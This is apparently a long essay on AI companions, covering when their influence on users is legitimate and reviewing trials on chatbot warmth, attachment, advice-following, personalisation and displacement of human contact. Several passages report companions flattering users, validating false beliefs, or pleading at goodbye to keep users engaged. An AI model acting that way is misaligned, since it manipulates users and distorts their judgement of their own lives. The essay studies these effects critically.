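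The nobleman's wife did not make him conservative, but a companion may have helped turn Ruth against her sister. If so, that is another reason to honour what she asked for in January. However, Ruth may also have learned something since then, for example that her sister lied about why she cancelled. An instruction that held whatever happened would prevent her from acting on that knowledge. A companion could reasonably ask what has changed before it drops the subject, as long as it accepts her answer.

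### Approval before and after

We can't distinguish Leo's case from Mina's by their scores, so we have to look at other facts about the companion's influence. One proposed test is reflective endorsement, or whether the user approves after careful thought, which is the standard Anthropic uses for reliance on Claude. This is a better test than whether people enjoyed the conversation, but the companion may have influenced the person doing the reflecting.

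Pettigrew illustrates the problem in a chapter on the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". Suppose a reader must choose between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, and will get so absorbed in either that she will be glad she chose it. Her future gladness then gives her no reason to prefer the thriller. If she would rather read the romance now, she should. Similarly, Ruth might be glad in March that she broke with her sister if the companion encouraged that, and equally glad that she reconciled if it encouraged that instead, so her approval would show little about which encouragement was better.

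Defenders of nudges have met the same difficulty. Sunstein and Thaler hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) calls people's own judgements a good but imperfect test of their welfare, and acknowledges that the phrase could refer to their judgement before or after the nudge. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses nudges towards experiences that change people's values, who may then approve only because of that change. Carroll and colleagues summarise Pettigrew's answer as requiring approval both before and after the nudge, and their own cautious test extends this idea to a long series of actions.

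Asking at both times protects Leo, who would say no in advance. It may also stop Mina's companion from urging her to go to Thursday's club, because she would say no too. Pettigrew's version is less strict, since it relies on an overall judgement that gives some weight to what a person will value at other times. Mina might hate the thought of the club and still think that, overall, she would be better off if her companion got her there.

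She might also want to have different preferences. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and finds his friends' joking a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. This wish is a preference about his preferences. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right, will gradually change him. If Mina wishes she enjoyed company, and Leo has no wish to become attached, their cases differ in a way the scores didn't reflect. Carroll and colleagues say their model can't represent such wishes directly, and suggest that including them could help identify which influences are legitimate.

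A companion could learn about these wishes by asking users early, before it has had much influence, whether there is anything about themselves that they'd like to change. If Mina had said that she wanted to be less shy, her answer would justify urging her. Asking wouldn't help with people who have never thought about the question, and the wishes can also change. After a year of hearing that she is too forgiving, Ruth may want to become a harder person.

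Companions can also help people reflect. Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* compares talking to one with keeping a diary. People can tell it things they would be embarrassed to tell a friend, and may notice inconsistencies in how they see themselves. But a companion has only the information its user chooses to share. It can't observe Ruth losing her temper on the phone or hear her sister's version, so it has little basis for correcting her if she is deceiving herself. An agreeable companion may make the deception worse. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable the companion is. Ruth's reflection would also be more reliable if she did some of it away from the companion.

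### Transparency, argument and exit

The test that Dworkin discusses, whether a person would reject an influence once they knew about it, also separates the two cases. Leo might laugh and log off if he learned that the companion says it misses him because people who hear this stay longer, whereas Mina's companion could be open about encouraging her to make friends. Transparency is less useful against slow changes, because a provider can't disclose an effect that it hasn't noticed. Open pressure can also work, since Leo, once attached, may stay even if he knows exactly why the companion is begging him to.

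Rational persuasion, which Kirk and colleagues recommend, sets a stricter condition. Mina's companion could tell her what the club does and remind her that she enjoyed something similar last year, but it could not use guilt to persuade her. This is a good rule for a single conversation, but over a year a companion can mislead without making any bad arguments. If it often mentions the cancelled visits and never the nephew's illness, Ruth will get a false picture of her sister even if everything it says is true.

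The condition would also exclude many good changes, because people often acquire new values by doing things. Pettigrew has seen friends become parents and come to value time with their children above time with their friends, without anyone arguing them into it. Mina will probably learn to like the club by going a few times. A companion that suggests one visit without giving much of an argument isn't manipulating her, as long as she can easily say no.

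Ease of exit therefore matters, and it is a reason to object to companions that plead when someone says goodbye. But it can't settle Leo's case, because once he is attached he doesn't want to leave. A break might be more informative. In the example, one evening of holding back makes him outgoing again, and he could then say what he thinks of the attachment. But an evening without urging would also make Mina shy again, and she might be relieved to have escaped the club. A break lets people judge the change from their earlier point of view, but it doesn't show whether they should trust that view over the later one.

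### Where the preference came from

The remaining proposal is to judge a preference by how the person came to have it. Two people may want the same thing, one because she thought about it and the other because someone wore her down. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines one kind of suspicious history. The title refers to the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have, without meaning to and without learning anything new about it. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available.

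A man whose friends have all moved away may decide that friends are overrated and that his AI companion is all he needs. If this is sour grapes, and he stopped wanting friends only because he couldn't have them, his contentment is weak evidence that the companion serves him well. One way to check is to ask what he would want if an old friend moved back. If he simply likes solitude, he would keep his evenings much as they are, but if it was sour grapes, he would want to spend some of them with his friend.

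Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. A woman who will never play professional football does well to lose interest in it and take up something she can do. Bruckner would use the person's own appraisal to tell good adaptations from bad ones. This test respects the widower who has come to enjoy his companion, knows why, and is content with the change. But the test relies on reflective endorsement, so it has the same weakness if the companion has influenced his appraisal.

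Shi takes a stricter view, writing that preferences people form when they have few alternatives "cannot be treated as freely chosen". In research Shi cites, older adults said they turned to AI because the people close to them were unavailable, or because they didn't want to be a burden or lose face. This is good reason to doubt that they prefer machines to people. As a general rule, though, Shi's statement would disqualify almost every preference, since everyone chooses from limited options. If a man has no visitors, that is a reason to help him find other company, but it would be cruel to tell him that his wish for a companion therefore doesn't count.

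Shi suggests designing companions with limits, such as being unavailable at certain hours, so that people sometimes look for support elsewhere. This might suit Leo, who has friends to call. It would do little for someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to call, and Shi elsewhere stresses that advice to contact friends or family can feel hollow to such people. The limits would therefore have to depend on whether the person has other support.

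A test based on history also has to account for the influences that shape every preference. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, argues that people's preferences and interests arise through their relationships with parents, friends, colleagues and others, and through the technology they use. On this view, there is no Ruth whom nobody has influenced. The inaction baseline describes Ruth under other influences, such as her job, city and family, which are not always better for her than a chatbot.

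This leads to a different idea of self-government, which philosophers call relational autonomy. Ruth can depend on other people and still make her own choices. She learned to think for herself partly from others, and she still needs people who take her opinions seriously and sometimes question them. Her autonomy depends on whether her relationships support or weaken her ability to form, examine and change her own views.

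Relational autonomy gives a reason to treat Leo and Mina differently. If Mina joins the club, she will meet people with their own opinions, some of whom may tell her the club is a waste of time, so she will have more ways to reconsider. If Leo spends his evenings with a companion that encourages him to stay, he will hear less from friends who might notice that he has changed. Schiller and colleagues point out that an AI assistant, unlike a human one, has no position in the world apart from its user's. Unlike Leo's friends, then, the companion has no life of its own to compare with his new one.

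The distinction is imperfect, since some clubs are cults and some companions encourage their users to see friends. Some people also think best alone, and a rule that counted friends would misjudge someone who is content with solitude. But the distinction draws attention to things that a person's own approval can't show, such as whether anyone outside the conversation can still disagree with them and be heard.

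When Ruth tells her companion to stop asking about her sister, it could agree and suggest that she mention the decision to Dana. Dana may think Ruth is right. Dana also remembers what Ruth wanted in January, and she hasn't spent the year learning about the sister from the companion.

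## Do people's immediate preferences mislead them?

Ruth could misjudge her companion even if her wishes had not changed since January. She might be delighted with it in the first week and bored by Easter. She might enjoy it for years although it did nothing for her loneliness. Or she might enjoy it because it agreed with her about her sister, and end up estranged from her sister. If such mistakes are common, a provider that trains a companion on how people feel straight after a conversation will build one that serves them poorly.

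### Setting a chatbot's warmth

The most detailed evidence comes from two trials that Kirk and colleagues published in December 2025. They used a steering vector to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while changing little else about it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it processes text, to push its replies towards a particular trait. Multiplying the list by a larger number strengthens the trait, and subtracting it produces the opposite.

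They trained their vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, at five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Positive strengths made the chatbot warm and relationship-seeking, negative ones made it cold and formal, and zero left it unchanged. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that each step up made the chatbot seem warmer without making it less coherent.

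Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can get a chatbot to abandon them. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five settings, either emotional topics or debates about government policy, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it. Nearly nine in ten completed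 the four weeks.

In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the same chatbots and answered questions again about a month later. People were randomly assigned to groups within each trial, so it's reasonable to attribute differences between those groups to the chatbots. But they weren't randomly assigned to a month of conversations or a single session, so comparisons between the two trials are weaker evidence.

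### Liking fell while wanting grew

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that she will barely enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. They measured wanting mainly by what they call separation distress, which is how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over.

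In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. So people had at first underrated the cold chatbots slightly more than they had overrated the warm ones.

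Other differences between warm and cold chatbots, averaged over the month or measured at its end, were mostly modest:

| What people reported, from 0 to 100 | Warm chatbots' lead over cold ones |
|---|---|
| Chatbot was engaging | 7.4 points |
| Chatbot was likeable | 5.4 points |
| Chatbot was helpful | 0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points |
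| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points |
| Seeing the chatbot as more a friend than a tool | 14.5 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | 4.9 points |

People came to like the warm chatbots less, but separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, and faster among people using the warm chatbots. A month with a warm chatbot also left people more interested in AI companionship, while a single session had no clear effect on that interest a month later.

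Because people can misreport their feelings, the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44 per cent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session. The warm chatbots did not get clearly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Almost 16 per cent of those people felt more negative towards it afterwards, so not every goodbye was a sign of affection.

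The warmth setting of 0.5, rather than the warmest, had the strongest effect on nearly every measure, including engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship. People also liked the warmest setting less. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. They placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3 on the same scale, fairly close to 0.5. A provider that kept adjusting its companion to suit users' reactions could end up near 0.5 without aiming for attachment.

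### The group that wanted more and liked it less

Because averages can hide differences between people, the researchers also estimated how each person's liking for the chatbot and separation distress changed over the month. Both rose for 45 per cent of people and fell for 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the chatbot more while their separation distress fell. The remaining 23 per cent enjoyed the conversations less but grew sadder about them ending, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign that dependence may be forming.

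To see whether warmth made this pattern more common, they calculated a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine of how many people have to be exposed to something for one more person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk. For warm chatbots compared with cold ones, the number was 23, or about 4 extra cases per 100 people. The results imply that the pattern appeared in roughly 21 per cent of people with a cold chatbot and 25 per cent of people with a warm one. Ruth's evenings are much closer to the emotional conversations in a second comparison, between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot and people who discussed politics with a cold one. There the number was 11, or about 9 extra cases per 100.

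"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They sorted people by the direction of the two changes, not by any diagnosis, so the 23 per cent includes even someone whose enjoyment fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point. The average rise in separation distress also came mostly from the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot permanently, and being sad about that doesn't necessarily mean they had become dependent on it. But the ending can't fully explain the difference between warm and cold chatbots, because both groups went through it.

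### No lasting gain in health

A companion might still be worth having if people came to enjoy it less but it made them healthier or less lonely. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires to measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

Warmth made no discernible difference to either. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus only a twentieth of a standard deviation. This is fairly good evidence that a month with a warm chatbot was neither much better nor much worse for the average person than a month with a cold one. Some people may still have benefited while others suffered.

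People who spent the month discussing emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations, so if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had debated policy would be in better emotional health about 52 times in 100. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group missed out on a benefit more than it was harmed, but random assignment doesn't support the comparison with the one-session group.

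These results may not apply to Ruth. The researchers chose the schedule, offered a menu of topics and paid people to come back, whereas she opens her app when she wants to and could stop when it bores her. Ten minutes a day is much less than a whole evening. The participants came from the general population, not from people who had sought out a companion or were in crisis. Llama-3.1-70B is also older and far less capable than the assistants people now use. A better model might stay interesting for longer, and people might become more attached to it.

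### Fading novelty in ordinary relationships

*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, describes an "addiction-like" pattern in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. But something similar happens in good relationships. Ruth probably finds Dana's calls less exciting than she did when they first met, but she would miss Dana far more now, and few people would call this a decline.

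Kirk and colleagues raise this objection and answer that in a healthy relationship, attachment deepens as the relationship matures and brings benefits. In their trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot each week, particularly if it was warm, and their health didn't improve. On this reading, people became more attached to the chatbot while getting less from it.

This answer is reasonable but not conclusive. Although the feeling of being understood declined, people with warm chatbots still felt about 10 points more understood over the month than people with cold ones. We also don't usually expect four weeks of a new friendship to change scores on a depression questionnaire. A fair test would have had a third group talk with a friendly stranger for ten minutes a day and answer the same questions. If those people also became fonder of their partners and a little bored with them, the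 pattern would have more to do with getting to know someone than with AI.

The comparison with addiction has problems too. A larger dose of an addictive drug typically creates more dependence, but the warmest chatbot created less attachment than the moderately warm one. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite damage to health or livelihood, which the trials did not find. Kirk and colleagues accept both points. They think time taken away from healthier activities may be a better model of the risk, though they warn that some vulnerable users come to serious harm.

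Failed attempts to stop using an AI companion would be a clearer sign of a problem than sadness at an ending. The trials' weekly questions did not cover such attempts or lost sleep, so the answers can't distinguish harmful attachment from ordinary fondness.

### Following advice without feeling better

People can also misjudge a companion by taking its advice more seriously than its effects warrant. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Each of them used one of eight versions of the chatbot, which differed in how cautious, practical or personalised the advice was. A control group talked about hobbies.

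Two to three weeks after discussing a problem with the chatbot, 75.6 per cent of people said they had followed its advice. People with the most serious problems were the least likely to follow it, but 62 per cent of them still did. People were about as likely to follow advice when the suggested step was costly or hard to reverse as when it was trivial.

These figures probably overstate the chatbot's influence. In the control group, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, though it had given them less advice, mostly about hobbies. Nobody checked what people had done. Someone who already meant to see a doctor could honestly report following the advice to see one.

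The advice brought no measurable gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than people who had talked about a hobby, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Three weeks may be too short for career advice to help. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how either group would have done without one. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, although these would have reached fewer than 1 per cent of participants.

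The short-lived dip in mood matters for training because if a provider rewarded its companion for how cheerful people felt at the end of a conversation, the companion would learn to steer conversations with Ruth away from her sister and towards her tomatoes. Anderson and colleagues compare such cases to hard exercise, which can hurt at the time and still be part of a happier life. Discussing a problem didn't leave people better off in this study, but the immediate discomfort wasn't a sign of lasting harm.

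### Preferring the reply that misleads

Flattery is the clearest case of people preferring something that may work against them. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models in a study published in *Science* in March 2026. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases. The 11 included the now-retired GPT-4o, so current models may behave differently.

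In all three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, flattering replies made people less willing to repair the relationship and surer that they were in the right. People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than the critical ones. In the two experiments with reported percentages, they were also 13 per cent more willing to return with similar questions. Some called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", although it had only repeated their own view. Unlike people eating chocolate cake, who usually know that it isn't health food, people who receive flattery may think they are getting an impartial opinion.

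In the new experiment, 801 people read an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. People trusted the replies less when they thought AI had written them. But flattery affected their judgement just as much under either label, and overall it lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 21 per cent. So reminding Ruth that her companion is software would probably not stop its praise from affecting her judgement.

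Participants in the experiments with imagined conflicts also wrote a letter to the other person. After a critical reply from the chatbot, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after a flattering one. The researchers left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the other person didn't exist. The paper's title mentions dependence, but Cheng and colleagues measured only whether people expected to use the chatbot again, not whether they came to rely on it.

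The evidence that flattery misled people is weaker for the 800 who discussed conflicts from their own lives. Nobody else heard the other person's side, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers based the imagined conflicts, by contrast, on posts whose writers other people had judged to be in the wrong.

People may also prefer warm chatbots partly because they flatter and agree with them. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30 per cent less accurate and 40 per cent more likely to validate users' false beliefs. Kirk and colleagues found the same tendency in their steered model. Its sycophancy score on a standard test rose from 37 per cent when it was very cold to 89 per cent when it was very warm, though the test covered a slightly wider range of settings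 than the trials. But when Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content, a friendly tone alone did not change people's judgement of the conflict. A provider could therefore try to keep the warmth and remove the flattery, though the Oxford results suggest that ordinary training tends to increase both.

### Closeness from repetition

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the common assumption that a companion wins people over by learning about them. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and the third's received no information about them.

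People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, but at about the same rate in all three groups. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory also made no difference to a chatbot's appeal, and participants thought warm chatbots had more memory than cold ones when neither had any. Ruth may feel that her companion knows her partly because it is friendly and she has talked to it so often.

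Personalisation did affect what people revealed. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details in each conversation grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Yet people in this group did not describe their conversations as any more intimate than the others did, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing. Personalisation also made people less willing to take advice in the first session, though willingness then grew in every group. This early reluctance is hard to interpret because the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember on the first day. The researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may have caused the reluctance.

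After five days, people in all groups found it more acceptable to seek friendship and care from chatbots than at the start. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day. The assigned topics also made the conversations unlike ordinary use.

Closeness rose in the Google DeepMind study, while people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt less understood as the weeks passed. Both findings could hold, because Kirk and colleagues first asked about this on a Friday, after five conversations, and the Google DeepMind study ended at that point. Closeness might rise for a week and then decline. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different questions and different chatbots, but it is a good reason to distrust any study of companions that stops after a few days.

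### What a month's delay would change

Ratings of single replies or short conversations measure warmth when it appeals to users most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warmer companion has an 11-point lead in engagement in the first session but only a 4-point lead by the twentieth. If it is also less accurate, and users would take off 6 points for the errors, they would rate the warmer version higher at first and the cooler one higher later. A provider that used only the early ratings would build a companion that its users would no longer choose after twenty sessions.

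After 20 sessions, people still found the warm chatbots more engaging, though by a smaller margin. Their immediate ratings exaggerated the preference but got its direction right. If two companions were equally accurate, the provider should build the same one whether it asked for ratings immediately or a month later.

Waiting wouldn't solve the problem of flattery either. Habituation partly corrects itself, because people notice when they are bored. Someone who has wrongly concluded that her sister is to blame doesn't notice her mistake, and she may rate the companion just as highly in March. The companion has also influenced the people who give later ratings. In the trial, people who were sadder about the conversations ending were also keener on future AI companionship, and this link was stronger with warm chatbots.

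### Whether being wrong means losing the choice

The trials don't support the conclusion that providers should stop giving people the warm companions they ask for. They compare groups, and Ruth may belong to the 45 per cent whose liking and attachment grew together. A provider also couldn't claim to protect her health by replacing her warm companion with a cold one, because the cold chatbots did no more for people's health than the warm ones.

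Proof that people's immediate preferences mislead them wouldn't settle who should decide. People misjudge how much they will enjoy new jobs, cities and kitchens, but they still choose for themselves. None of these studies tested whether a provider predicts a user's interests better than the user does. In the studies of warmth, advice and personalisation, researchers assigned people to a chatbot, so they didn't learn what happens when someone overrules a user's choice.

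The evidence gives providers good reason to change how they train companions. Ruth never chose to have her companion trained on first impressions, so using later ratings or better measures wouldn't override any decision of hers. Kirk and colleagues also suggest letting users pick their chatbot's personality, as some providers already do, but they warn that this choice can affect attachment and beliefs as well as style. A new user would choose on the first day, when the warm option has its greatest advantage. The provider could tell her that people in a trial found warm chatbots less engaging as the weeks passed and came to like cooler ones more. It could also let her try both and ask again after a month. If Ruth still wants the warm one, these trials give the provider no grounds to refuse.

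## Do AI companions displace human contact?

If Ruth keeps her warm companion, she may lose some human contact, which ratings of the companion don't measure. Since she moved, she has talked with it most evenings and has heard less from her old friends. Whether the companion caused that depends on what she would otherwise have done with those evenings.

Displacement means losing human contact because time, attention or requests for help go to an AI instead. Ruth loses time with Dana if she talks to the companion until Dana has gone to bed, and she gives Dana less attention if she reads its messages while they are on the phone. If she asks it for the soup recipe she used to get from her sister, she loses a reason to call her sister. De Freitas suggests that someone who feels responsible for a companion that acts hurt or needy may also give it care that would otherwise have gone to people. Researchers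 still have to test this prediction.

A companion can also supplement human contact. It might comfort Ruth at three in the morning, when she wouldn't have called anyone, or help her work out how to start a difficult call to her sister.

### Why lonely users prove little

Surveys often find that people who use AI for company are lonelier than people who don't. This could be because AI companions displace human contact, or because loneliness leads people to seek out AI companions.

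Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people are lonely and 100 are not. Forty of the lonely people and 10 of the others start using a companion, and it has no effect on any of them. In a survey, 40 of the 50 users would then be lonely (80 per cent), compared with 60 of the 150 non-users (40 per cent). Users would be twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the companion caused none of the difference.

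A third factor can also cause both loneliness and companion use. Ruth's move took her away from her friends and left her with empty evenings, so she might have become lonelier and started using a companion even if neither change affected the other.

Researchers can survey the same people repeatedly to see whether loneliness or companion use changed first, but this doesn't rule out common causes. A man whose marriage is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and be lonelier in July because his wife has left.

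Random assignment deals with both problems because chance decides who gets the chatbot. But what a trial can measure also depends on what the comparison group does. If one group chats for ten minutes a day and another plays a game for ten minutes, both give up the same amount of time, so the trial can measure the effects of the conversation but not of losing that time. A direct test of displacement would randomly give companions to people who want them, or take them away from people who already rely on them, and record for months how much everyone in the study sees other people. None of the main studies does all of this.

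AI companions cannot explain every decline in human contact, because people were already speaking less before modern chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded short parts of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or about 28 per cent over the period.

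### Relief that doesn't build up

In experiments by De Freitas and three colleagues, talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely for a while, mainly because they felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a stranger. People who used the companion every day for a week kept getting this relief, but it didn't accumulate. If Ruth's companion works the same way, she may feel less lonely after talking to it one evening, but just as lonely the next evening.

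A longer experiment found less benefit. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers used principles from relationship research to make Sam consistently supportive. Students in both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with their partner.

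Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among the students who texted another student. Texting Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing a journal entry did. The researchers had thought that the chatbot might help as much as a random student.

These results can both be right, because De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured how people felt right after a conversation, while Li and colleagues measured loneliness after two weeks. The comparison with another student may also have favoured the human. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Another student can also become a friend and introduce someone to other people, which is a real advantage of meeting people outside the experiment too.

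Li and colleagues did not test whether students gave up human contact to talk to Sam. Their results suggest that students would lose little by talking to Sam instead of writing a diary, but would miss a chance to become less lonely if they talked to Sam instead of a classmate. Someone like Ruth, who is new to a city, might benefit more from being introduced to another newcomer than from a better chatbot.

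### Trials that assign people a chatbot

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT. Participants typed or talked to one of two voices, and discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

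People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. This doesn't establish displacement, because the researchers assigned which version of the chatbot people used but not how much they used it. Someone having a lonely month might well have talked to it for longer. As De Freitas notes, the trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier or less sociable.

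In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a control group, playing word games on a device. Participants answered questions about their loneliness, sense of belonging and how they felt about the time they spent with others. Using Replika made no significant difference to their social health or relationships overall.

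This is some reassurance about short daily conversations, but it is weak evidence about displacement. The word games took up as much time as Replika, so comparing the two groups can't show any effect of lost time. The trial was also small. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Repeated surveys can make a trial more sensitive, but a small effect could still have gone undetected.

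Guingrich and Graziano also found that the people who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, with experiences and intentions of its own. People who saw it that way reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends.

A greater impact could be good or bad. Participants rated Replika's effect on their social lives from harmful to helpful, but for this analysis the researchers counted only how far each rating was from neutral. A woman who said Replika had greatly helped her marriage would score the same as one who said it had greatly harmed hers. The result suggests that people who want company may be more open to a companion's influence. Since nobody was randomly assigned to see Replika as human, something else about these people could also explain the link.

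Four weeks after the study ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to De Freitas. But the participants, unlike Ruth, had taken up Replika because the study paid them to. In the much larger, month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth likewise made no discernible difference to people's social health.

### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia to see what happens when people choose for themselves whether to use chatbots socially. They sent four surveys, four months apart, and 979 people completed all of them. At any given time, 26 to 30 per cent of participants were using chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking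 company.

In one study, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their social use of chatbots also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This is evidence both that isolation leads people to use chatbots and that using them increases isolation, and the two effects could reinforce each other. Ruth might turn to the companion because she is lonely, become lonelier, and turn to it more.

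However, the evidence for harm depends on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. They found this evidence using a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted feeling less connected.

Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that an effect on only one measure makes sense, because people's overall sense of connection is more stable and a few months with a chatbot probably wouldn't change it much. That is plausible, but the result could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

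They also asked about events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, which could affect both loneliness and chatbot use, but no list can cover everything that might happen to someone in four months. Both measures also concern how connected people felt. Ruth could feel more isolated while seeing Dana as often as ever, perhaps because Dana now seems less understanding than the companion.

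Researchers can also study people's own choices by comparing users' online posts from before and after they start using a companion with posts by similar people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a 2026 paper that combined this method with users' own accounts, suggests that companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen their distress over time. Aalto University quotes one of its researchers, Talayeh Aledavood, as stressing that the effects depend heavily on context.

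### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the study that looks most directly for displacement among companion users. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It measured three aspects of use: how large a part chatbots played in a person's daily life, whether the person used them for companionship, and how much the person confided in them.

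People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to remain heavy users. A year later, they were also more likely to be using chatbots for companionship and to be confiding in them more. This held even after the researchers accounted for initial companionship use, so people who start using chatbots for other reasons can come to use them for companionship.

But people's use at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. In the second survey, heavier users reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results support displacement.

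They estimate the size of this effect by multiplying the two links. For intensity of use, a person one standard deviation above average scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time with other people. Each standard deviation of time with others went with roughly 0.14 standard deviations of well-being. The result is

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02,

which means that heavier use went with lower well-being by a fiftieth of a standard deviation through reduced contact. The estimates for companionship and confiding were about the same. Few people would notice a difference that small in their own lives.

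Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being, but their estimates don't clearly support this. After they accounted for contact, the remaining link was between −0.05 and −0.06, more than twice as large as the part explained by contact. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero doesn't show that contact explained the link.

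A more serious problem is that the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, and compared it with chatbot use and well-being from that same survey. If a man's friends moved away in the spring, he might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to chatbots more by the summer. He would fit the results even though his chatbot use hadn't displaced any human contact.

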